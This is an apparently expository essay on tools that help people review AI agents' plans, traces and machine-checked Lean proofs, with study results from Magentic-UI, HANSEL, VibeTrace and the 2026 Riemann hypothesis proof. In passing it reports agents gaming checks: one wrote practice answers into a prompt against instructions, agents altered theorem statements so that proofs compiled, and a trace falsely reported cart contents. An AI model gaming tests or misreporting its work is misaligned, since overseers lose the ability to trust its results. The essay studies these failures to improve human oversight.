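If later steps no longer make sense after an edit, Cocoa replaces them with new ones. This makes the plan less viscous, because the user doesn't have to repair it by hand. But the new steps are unchecked, and they can replace steps the user had already checked.

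### Showing what has changed in a plan

Three participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. One way to do this is a diff like those programmers use. Suppose the shop's website is down and the agent revises its first step:

```
- 1. Download the June orders from the shop's website.
+ 1. Take the June orders from the backup of 25 June.
  2. Remove duplicate orders.
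  3. Write a one-page summary of sales.
```

A reviewer can see immediately that the orders will come from somewhere else. But step 3 is not marked, although its summary will now leave out the last five days of June. Code diffs have the same weakness. A better display would also mark the unchanged steps that depend on the changed one. A program could identify those steps from the table of what each step reads.

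Comparing each new plan with the one the person originally approved would also help. If the tool shows only the latest revision, several small changes could add up to a large one without the reviewer noticing. However, three participants in the Magentic-UI study thought it was excessive to approve a plan again after requesting the change themselves. None of these studies tested showing people the differences between plans, so it isn't known whether that would help them reject bad revisions.

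### Errors that appear only in execution

Some errors are never in the plan, so no display of the plan can reveal them:

| Error | When a reviewer can see it |
|---|---|
| A necessary step is missing | Before execution, if the reviewer knows the step is necessary |
| Steps are in the wrong order | Before execution, especially if the display shows what each step reads and changes |
| A step has an unwanted effect | Before execution, if the plan mentions the effect |
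| The agent presses the wrong button | During or after execution |
| The agent picks an unsuitable option | During or after execution |

The trip to Japan in He and colleagues' study is an example of the last row. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent acted automatically, 3 to 6 per cent of results were correct, compared with 22 to 23 per cent when people could correct its actions. Across all tasks, about a third of the 717 top-rated plans led to wrong results. A good plan may even make such errors easier to miss, since *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people sometimes accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

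*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tried to add adults to a hotel booking by pressing the "+" beside "children". The paper's tool uses earlier runs to add checks to the steps of a saved plan. A check might be that the page now shows two adults, and the plan includes instructions for the agent if it doesn't. With these plans, success rates across 15 web tasks rose from 24.2 to 70.1 per cent. These rates measure the agent's performance rather than people's review of its work, but the checks also give a reviewer something specific to look for at each step.

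In the shop's plan, a check before step 5 could require that orders.csv still exists and covers all of June. This would catch both the early deletion and the incomplete backup, but the agent could still send the customers' addresses.

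## Records of what an AI agent did

Once an agent has finished, a reviewer can inspect its trace, the record of its steps, reasons and observations. The trace of an agent that browses the web typically lists the pages it opened and the buttons it pressed, with screenshots and a few words about why. A trace may reveal mistakes that never appear in a plan, such as a wrong click or a bad guess.

Traces are diffuse because most steps are routine, and the final answer often doesn't show which steps it depends on. The definitions of the dimensions therefore suggest that reviewers will miss small choices that affect the answer. This prediction again goes beyond what Green and Blackwell wrote.

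### How a guessed price becomes a wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could follow the trace as the agent worked. In one task, a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old planned to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent had to work out how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

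Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the right answer.

With invented prices, the end of such a trace might look like this:

```
 7. Opened the ticket page. Adult ticket: $40. Under 4: free.
 8. Looked for the price of a child's ticket. Not found.
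 9. Opened the membership page. Passes for this family: $250.
10. Estimated the child's ticket at $20.
11. Calculated 4 x (2 x 40 + 20) - 250 = 150.
```

Answer: the family would save $150.
```

The answer of $150 looks reasonable and the arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the guess in step 10 about the price of a child's ticket. Nothing in the answer shows this, so the link is a hidden dependency. Because the family goes four times, each dollar of error in the child's price changes the answer by four dollars. If a child's ticket actually costs $30, the family would save $190.

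The real task had other details that could make the answer wrong. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures, either the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard could only have increased the number of answers marked wrong.

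Nine of the 12 participants found the reasoning text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Several looked mainly at the final answer. The participant who saw that the agent was using an unofficial website decided to trust it anyway.

Reading more carefully would not always have helped, because a trace can be false. In a pizza-ordering task, the trace recorded three items added to the cart, and one participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. A reviewer has to compare the trace with the screen to catch that error, so it helps to have them side by side.

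### Three ways to shorten a trace

In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three shorter displays that the researchers had made by hand. Each display linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was always available.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. For the aquarium task, it might look like this:

```
find ticket prices ---> find pass prices ---> calculate saving
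```

The cited summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the screenshots behind them. The third display listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed:

```
Requirements
  [x] Covers two adults and children aged 5 and 2
  [x] Covers four visits in a year
  [ ] Uses the aquarium's price for each ticket
Assumptions
  - A child's ticket costs $20.
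  - The family does not live in Washington State.
```

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |

The first row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. The researchers did not balance the tasks across the designs, so the tasks may account for some of these apparently large differences. Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. One of the wrong answers shown as a flowchart was a link to an outdated or otherwise incorrect set of dog genome files, which most people would struggle to judge. One of the wrong answers shown with the list was a set of five gyms supposedly within five miles of a museum, which anyone with a map could check, and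 only two of them qualified.

The scoring also differed between displays. Participants could say that they had too little information to decide. The researchers counted this response as correct for both wrong answers shown with the cited summary, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

People who used the list also spent the most time and opened the full trace most often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. They may have caught more errors because the list led them to read further. But time alone can't explain the flowchart's poor result, since people caught more errors with the cited summary in much less time.

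The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Six said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The aquarium flowchart shows how this can happen. The agent was right to find the prices and then calculate the saving, but the flowchart looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up.

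Whether a process is reasonable is also a vaguer question than whether an answer is right. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automated and human judgements of agents' work agreed less on the quality of the process than on the outcome, and attributes this to process judgements being more subjective.

### A faster check that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant screenshot and passage in the trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a red cross marked it as contradicted, and a yellow question mark meant the agent had not found enough information. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

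The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. The formula then reduces the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Participants who caught a wrong answer took 270.8 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the combined design. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation of about 61.7 gives −0.67. Correcting for sample size gives a g of −0.65, a medium effect. This figure covers only wrong answers that people caught. Across all tasks, the combined design saved about 12 seconds, with a g of −0.29.

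Accuracy rose from 72.9 per cent with the ordinary trace to 77.1 per cent with the combined design, a small effect (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that the whole gain came from right answers, of which participants accepted 22 out of 24 with the first display and all 24 with the second. The averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the wrong-acceptance rate was 46 per cent for both.

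Confidence did change. After each judgement, participants rated how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average confidence when participants accepted | Ordinary trace | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| A wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The rise in the second row has a g of 0.85, but there were only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. If the pattern is real, the combined design removed a useful warning. People using it were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they were right. With the ordinary trace, they tended to be less confident when they accepted a wrong answer, so a team could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer.

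Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly responsible. They added the ticks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met received a green tick. In the aquarium example, an agent that took the child's price from an unreliable website might have reported it as the official price, and the researchers would then have ticked the one requirement that mattered. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as sums, and to miss errors elsewhere.

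The experiment may understate how much the combined design can help. All participants could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which would have helped them with either display. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### Would the dimensions have predicted this?

Before these studies, someone using the dimensions could easily have favoured the flowchart because it is compact, makes the sequence explicit and shows all the main steps at once. *From Review to Reuse*, the experiment on finished office tasks, found that a graph of an agent's steps helped people recognise errors. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) had also suggested that workflow diagrams might be better for showing what an agent does than for designing one. The same person might have criticised the list for separating the answer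 from the steps that led to it. Participants did complain about this, and one said the context was "very torn apart".

Once the results are known, it is just as easy to explain why the list did better. The flowchart's arrows show the order of the steps, but the reviewer needs to know what the answer relied on. The list of assumptions shows this hidden dependency directly.

This explanation is plausible, but the framework did not provide it in advance, and its definitions would have fitted the opposite result almost as well. Someone has to decide which dimension matters most before using the framework to choose one display over another.

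The third study partly tests the explanation, and the result is discouraging. If people catch more errors because they can see the agent's assumptions, adding the assumptions to the trace should have raised the number caught above 13, but it did not. However, some of the errors in that study probably had little to do with assumptions. For example, the agent was asked which Apple directors had not held top executive positions when they joined the board, and it named only one of the three who qualified. A list of the agent's assumptions would not necessarily show that it had missed the other two.

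A reader who can see an assumption may still not know whether it is true. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that warns people about possible mistakes by agents analysing data. The most common mistakes, at 56 per cent, were unverified assumptions about how the data was organised. But users were more likely to act on warnings with an obvious fix than on those that required knowledge of the subject. Similarly, the assumption "A child's ticket costs $20" helps only a reader who knows the price or is willing to look it up.

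In a fairer test, researchers would sort the errors by type before anyone saw the results. Under the match-mismatch hypothesis, a flowchart should help people notice missing or misplaced steps, while a list of assumptions should help them notice unsupported facts. The second study contains a hint of this. One task was to find hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant who saw the flowchart noticed that no step checked whether the reviewers had children. Researchers could plant both kinds of error in the same runs, then show each run as a flowchart to some people and as a list to others. If the list worked better for both kinds, this use of the hypothesis would be wrong.

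### Showing the pages behind an answer

Another approach is to show reviewers less of the trace and let them do more with it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) began by measuring how much of a trace people need. Two researchers read 96 web-agent traces, 1,177 steps in all, and marked the steps someone would need to see how the agent reached its answer. About 25 per cent qualified, or roughly three of twelve steps per task. The rest were mostly steps such as loading home pages, repeating failed searches and following paths the agent later abandoned.

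Leaving out failed attempts can hide errors. In the aquarium trace, it would remove the best clue to the error, step 8, where the agent looked for the child's price and didn't find it. Zhang and colleagues point out that missing evidence can be a warning. In one of their traces, the agent answered from its own knowledge without visiting any relevant page, so there was nothing to display. But a reviewer is less likely to notice missing evidence when the display has a page for the adult price and the passes and lacks only one for the child's ticket.

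The tool uses a language model to select the pages behind an answer. It then reopens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms, filters and scroll positions restored and the important parts highlighted. An ordinary link might open the website without these settings. In one example, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in nearby Highland Park. The reviewer can see the wrong location, change it on the page and get new results with the other filters still in place. In the framework's terms, the tool improves visibility and allows progressive evaluation, because the reviewer can try another search on the spot.

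In one study, 14 participants each checked eight answers from an AI agent, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and, for the other four, a display that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. Both displays included the step-by-step trace. Participants took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the other display.

These averages exclude the 24 of 112 trials in which people submitted a wrong answer. When the researchers included those trials, they found almost the same time saving, about 45 seconds instead of 43. The check matters because excluding wrong answers would leave out the worst cases of a tool that led people to approve errors quickly.

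The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Participants submitted the right answer in 82.1 per cent of trials with HANSEL and 75.0 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL (67.9 per cent) and 17 of 28 without it (60.7 per cent). Participants had to find the right answer, not just reject the agent's, so some who failed may have noticed a problem but been unable to fix it.

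Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. These averages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether people became overconfident in their mistakes, as they apparently did in the third Magentic-UI study. But some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were correct.

In trials that ended in a right answer, participants also stayed inside the tool more often with HANSEL (23 of 46) than with the other display (2 of 42). Staying there saves time when the tool has chosen the right pages. But in a separate test, HANSEL's language model missed about 14 per cent of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and a reviewer who never leaves the tool is unlikely to find those.

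### Understanding a trace and judging it

Two other tools produced clearer gains in accuracy, but participants in those studies answered different questions. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, a program that shows an agent's actions, timings, files and terminal commands in separate views. Eight participants answered questions about what agents had done, such as how the agents had spent their time and which files they had produced. With AgentGUI, participants took 90 seconds per question and got 93 per cent right, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with an existing dashboard. The questions came with guidance on where to find the relevant information, so the quiz mainly measured how easily people could look things up.

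In one trace, the agent's task was to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical exam questions. It wrote the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, although it had been told not to. The model then scored 100 per cent on the practice questions and 42 per cent on the real test. A participant could correctly report which files the agent wrote and how long it took without realising that it had cheated, so answering such questions is different from review. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether anyone noticed the cheating.

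Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, came closer to testing review. Their tool VibeTrace draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with the diagram and five with ordinary logs. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. People got 95 per cent right with the diagram and 76 per cent with the logs, and took 44.0 seconds with the diagram compared with 99.7 with the logs.

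However, VibeTrace colours failed actions red. In one example, a search tool refused further requests, a command was too long, and the agent tried to use a tool it didn't have. The software had already recorded all three as failures. VibeTrace would not mark the $20 guess in the aquarium trace, because writing down a guess is not a failed action. In another example, an agent built an application without first asking the user about its visual style. The user disliked the style, which they discovered from the finished application.

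The results from the four tools suggest that a better display helps more with questions about a trace than with judging the agent's answer:

| Display | What participants had to do | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | Look up facts about a run | 80% | 93% |
| VibeTrace | Answer questions about a run, including some about errors | 76% | 95% |
| HANSEL | Give the right answer when the agent's was wrong | 61% | 68% |
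| Combined Magentic-UI design | Recognise that the agent's answer was wrong | 54% | 54% |

The studies used different agents, tasks and comparison displays, so the sizes of the gains are not strictly comparable. But the pattern could explain why VibeTrace's diagram did well while the Magentic-UI flowchart did badly. A diagram of the process suits questions about the process, but participants in the Magentic-UI study had to check facts to find most of the errors.

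Reviewers looking for errors may need to start near the beginning of a trace. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, analysed 1,794 traces of coding agents and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. A red mark late in a trace may therefore show a consequence of an earlier mistake that the display does not mark.

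Some early mistakes are choices between reasonable options, which a reviewer can judge only by knowing the alternatives. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked to see paths that the agent had not taken. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for long research projects that draws a tree of the directions an agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. In its example, an agent runs 46 experiments overnight and adopts a scoring rule that throws away partly correct answers. The rule could affect every result but would be easy to miss in a transcript covering hours of work.

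In one study, 14 researchers rated the agent's decisions as easier to understand with Atlas than with a standard chat display, and said that reviewing took less effort. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study also liked seeing the agent's assumptions, but still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Researchers could test whether the tree helps people catch mistakes by planting a bad scoring rule in a run and counting how many people object to it.

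## Machine-checked proofs and the statements people must still read

A reviewer reading an agent's trace has to decide which steps deserve attention. In a mathematical proof every step matters, but a computer can check all of them if someone writes the proof in a precise enough language. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. People or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as Lean code, and a program called the kernel checks the proofs.

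Once Lean has checked a proof, the reviewer doesn't need to read it, but somebody still has to read the theorem and every definition it relies on. Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem has the same meaning as its informal original, a property known as statement faithfulness.

A line of Lean can look much like ordinary mathematics, so its closeness of mapping seems good even when a familiar symbol follows an unfamiliar rule. The definition that sets the rule is often in another file, which makes it a hidden dependency. The way these two dimensions are defined suggests that reviewers will miss mistakes that come from a familiar-looking symbol or a definition they haven't opened, but Green and Blackwell's published profiles do not cover this kind of reading.

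### What Lean guarantees

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), gives a small example in his slides *Lean*. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some natural number k, so to prove that 3 is odd, an author has to supply a suitable k. Lean rejects the proof if the author supplies 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and accepts it if the author supplies 1.

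A long proof consists of many such steps, each of which follows from definitions, earlier theorems or axioms. Most projects use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms any theorem depends on. Authors can write `sorry` where a proof is missing and still compile the file, but the same command shows that the proof is incomplete.

Lean guarantees that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. Langley adds two practical exceptions. Someone may have to adapt the proof later, and a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory.

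The kernel is a program and can have bugs, and AI agents became good at finding them in 2026. In response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless explicitly told to. For most reviewers, a wrong statement is probably a greater risk than a faulty checker.

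### When 0 − 1 equals 0

Here is a theorem in Lean, without its proof:

```
theorem smaller (n : ℕ) : n - 1 < n
```

The inequality n - 1 < n fails when n = 0, because n has type ℕ, the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative. The inequality therefore becomes 0 < 0 for n = 0, although it holds for n = 3, where it becomes 2 < 3. A reader thinking of integers will miss the error, because subtracting 1 from an integer always makes it smaller.

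An author could repair the theorem by replacing ℕ with ℤ (the integers) or by requiring n > 0. The two repairs give different theorems, and nothing in the code shows which one the author wanted.

Close resemblance to ordinary notation is normally an advantage, but here it misleads the reader because the minus sign means something slightly different. The only clue on the line is the ℕ. In an editor, the reader can open the definition of subtraction with a click, but has no reason to do so if nothing looks odd.

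This mistake does limited harm, since the theorem is false and cannot be proved in Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a more famous example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Stated for all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

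Mistakes that make a theorem too weak are more dangerous. Suppose a bank wants a proof that withdrawals never leave an account overdrawn (the example is invented):

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0
```

Lean accepts a very short proof of this, because every natural number is at least 0. If the account holds 50 and the customer withdraws 80, Lean computes 50 − 80 = 0. The theorem is true but doesn't show whether a customer can overdraw. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) uses the same rule to write a trivial statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem about primes. Six checkers accepted the proof.

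People often notice that a statement is too strong when nobody can prove it. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove, so reviewers should look first for extra assumptions, missing cases and definitions that make the conclusion trivial.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Even experts make these mistakes and overlook them. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed each statement for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions and misreadings of the paper. Then they ran several audits with AI models and checked the findings themselves:

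| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant issue | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |

22 per cent of the statements that had passed expert review were wrong. Calculating the experts' wrong-acceptance rate would also require the number of faulty statements they caught. The team fixed the mistakes before releasing the statements, and nobody has found another since. But 36 of the 50 theorems were in the easiest of five categories to state, so statements of harder theorems might contain more errors.

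The audit instructions suggested testing special cases and trying to prove or disprove simple consequences, which is a form of progressive evaluation. This works well for the subtraction example, because anyone who tries n = 0 will find the problem even if they don't suspect the minus sign.

Browning and colleagues also give figures for Formal Conjectures, a larger collection of mostly open problems. By October 2026 it held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to wrong statements, or about 14 per 100. Some statements may have needed more than one correction.

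*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 that translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean compiled 198 of the translations, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those, or 27 per cent, did not match the original. Letting the agent read Lean's error messages and try again raised the number that compiled, but nearly half of the gain came from translations that failed the faithfulness test. Lean's feedback helps an agent write valid code, and the easiest way to do that may be to change what the theorem says.

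Newer models do much better. An automatic judge rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two AI models reviewed these more closely and classed only four as translation errors. This count excludes any errors the judge accepted.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as faithful. Three people independently judged 59 translations by another system, and pairs of them agreed on 75.9 to 91.1 per cent. The majority considered 47 of the 59, about 80 per cent, faithful. Two reviewers who each approved 80 per cent of the translations at random would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so 75.9 per cent agreement is not much better than chance.

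In one disputed case, the original statement was that a certain function preserved multiplication and was injective, meaning that it never gives two inputs the same output. The Lean version included only injectivity, because the function's type already guaranteed that it preserved multiplication. Two reviewers rejected the Lean version and one accepted it. A hidden dependency on the function's type may have made a correct statement look incomplete.

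### Putting the theorem beside its source

A natural remedy is to show the original and the formal statement together. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a system for researchers in economics and computation who want to verify their papers without learning Lean. The system collects a paper's definitions and theorems, without the proofs, in one short file. A dashboard shows each original statement beside the Lean version and a translation of the Lean back into ordinary notation. The AI model that writes this translation does not have access to the paper, so it cannot copy the original. The reviewer records whether the statements match.

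For the subtraction example, such a display might contain the following:

| Original | Lean | Translated back |
|---|---|---|
| For every integer n, n − 1 is less than n. | `∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 < n` | For every natural number n, the larger of n − 1 and 0 is less than n. |

The third column shows the special rule. But a model could have written "n − 1 is less than n", which would make the mistake harder to notice. Models summarising ordinary programs have made similar errors by relying on the names in the code instead of what the code did.

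Names are a particular problem when they refer to definitions elsewhere. One theorem in the library uses a definition called `JensenConvex` to state that a quantity is convex, which roughly means that its graph curves upwards. If that definition were wrong, the Lean line would look the same, and a translation might still use the word "convex". Garg also shows a five-line definition of Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options under uncertainty, and admits that someone unfamiliar with Lean, Garg included, can't easily tell whether it is right.

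By July 2026 the library covered 20 papers in full and four in part, with 986,391 lines of Lean. People had rarely used the dashboard, so AI judges had done most of the checking. These judges were based on the same agent that wrote the Lean and may share its misunderstandings. The dashboard improves juxtaposability, but there is little evidence yet about how many errors people catch with it.

Another approach is to start from the paper and ask which of its results the code really contains. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, present LeanTrail, which gives each definition and theorem in a paper one of five labels:

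| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Formalized | A Lean statement matches the paper, and its proof is complete |
| Statement only | A Lean statement matches, but its proof is unfinished or its status is unknown |
| Partial | The closest statement differs in a way that matters |
| Blueprint only | The result appears in the project's plan but not in the code |
| Missing | Nothing matches |

A language model judges whether the statements match, and an ordinary program checks whether the proof is complete. The model can therefore be wrong about what a theorem means, but its mistakes cannot cause an unfinished proof to be counted as complete.

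In one project, the paper claimed that a single constant works for every set of numbers, but the Lean version allowed a different constant for each set. The two formal statements would contain nearly the same symbols in a different order, so a reader could easily miss the difference even with both on the screen.

On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail chose the right label about 92 per cent of the time with either of two models. That figure was raised by 50 items that were missing altogether, which the models almost always recognised as missing. Roughly 15 per cent of the other 48 received the wrong label. With GPT-6 Sol, LeanTrail never overstated progress. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it labelled few items "Formalized", and 18 per cent of those labels were wrong. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the label before relying on it.

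A reviewer who starts from the paper can find omissions that the code alone does not reveal. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and the Xena post counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed that it did.

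Neither approach removes the need to check definitions. Lean Atlas, a tool that Venturim and colleagues mention, uses the network of dependencies to narrow down what a person needs to review, which can save a lot of reading. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter.

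When he wrote the post, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that they are right. It is good evidence against many possible mistakes. If the code described one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably lack a real group, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. But if a definition were too broad, the list might include every real group for the wrong reason, and the proof would still succeed.

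### Following the definitions to the bottom

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) carried out a much more thorough audit in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*. They used AI agents to formalise a central part of the proof of MIP* = RE, a theorem about what quantum-entangled provers can convince a questioner of. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean, and the formalisation took 63 days.

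The agents sometimes made a hard proof easier by changing what they had to prove, which Lu and colleagues call statement drift. At one point the original paper shows that two expressions are equal. In an early draft, an agent defined the first expression as the second, so the equality was true by definition. That draft compiled, as did another in which the agent assumed the existence of an object that the theorem was supposed to construct.

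This made the number of `sorry` placeholders, the usual measure of progress, misleading. On 29 April only one remained, although 114 of the 283 items the team was tracking were still not fully formalised. When the team restored the intended statements, the number rose from one to ten, even though the project was now closer to proving the right theorem.

At the end, one of the original paper's authors checked the main theorem against the published mathematics and, with the rest of the team, traced the definitions down to Lean's most basic terms. This deals with the hidden dependencies directly, but few projects have someone who knows exactly what the theorem should mean.

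The work also produced 25 notes about places where the paper and the formal version disagreed. Some led to repairs in the Lean code and others to corrections of the paper. For example, the published theorem required k ≥ md, but the proof needed k ≥ 400md. A literal translation would have copied this misprint. Reviewers who find a mismatch therefore have to work out which version is wrong, which a side-by-side display doesn't show.

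### An audit that found no errors

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results produced by an internal model, with written papers and Lean proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of these results and found no surviving confirmed error in any main result.

The reports differed in depth, and three of the ten results had only one report each. For a theorem in geometry, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones, because some steps in the written argument were too compressed to verify. So an error count of zero is stronger evidence for some results than for others, depending on how much of each the reviewers could check.

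One report did claim an error, but its author was reading a damaged formula. The paper used a bar over a letter to mean that an event did not happen. The reviewer's PDF text extractor dropped the bar without any visible sign, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the project withdrew it after looking at the original page.

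A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement is faithful, this mismatch casts no doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked a proof of that statement. But someone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be reading an argument that no program has checked.

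### Seventeen million lines

The gap between checking a proof and understanding it is widest for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no human-readable paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

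The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts review what goes into Mathlib, Lean's main library. It already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make this proof easier. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Anyone checking what had been proved could therefore ignore the other 17 million lines.

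The release also includes a proof of a generalised hypothesis about a larger family of functions, with its own statements for this. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements clause by clause and finds that two depend on a strict inequality. Replacing "<" with "≤" would include points where the claim is false. Lean would have exposed that mistake, since no proof could succeed, but a condition that excluded too many points would have produced a weaker theorem that still passed every check.

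On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a "readable" one of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the original proof and the compact edition and found no errors in either (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The reduction in length made no difference to what the checkers could establish. One independent checker had got through the whole original in under 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded. For a person, the difference is enormous. Developers in one experiment on code review covered about 20 lines a minute when reading a large change. At that speed, which is surely too fast for a difficult proof, the three versions would take this long to read:

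| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 14,000 hours, or about seven working years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 250 hours |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 63 hours |

The "readable" edition is four times as long as the compact one. Diffuseness is a drawback when it adds repetition, but a proof that omits intermediate steps leaves the reader more to work out. Someone who wants to understand the argument might therefore finish the longer edition sooner.

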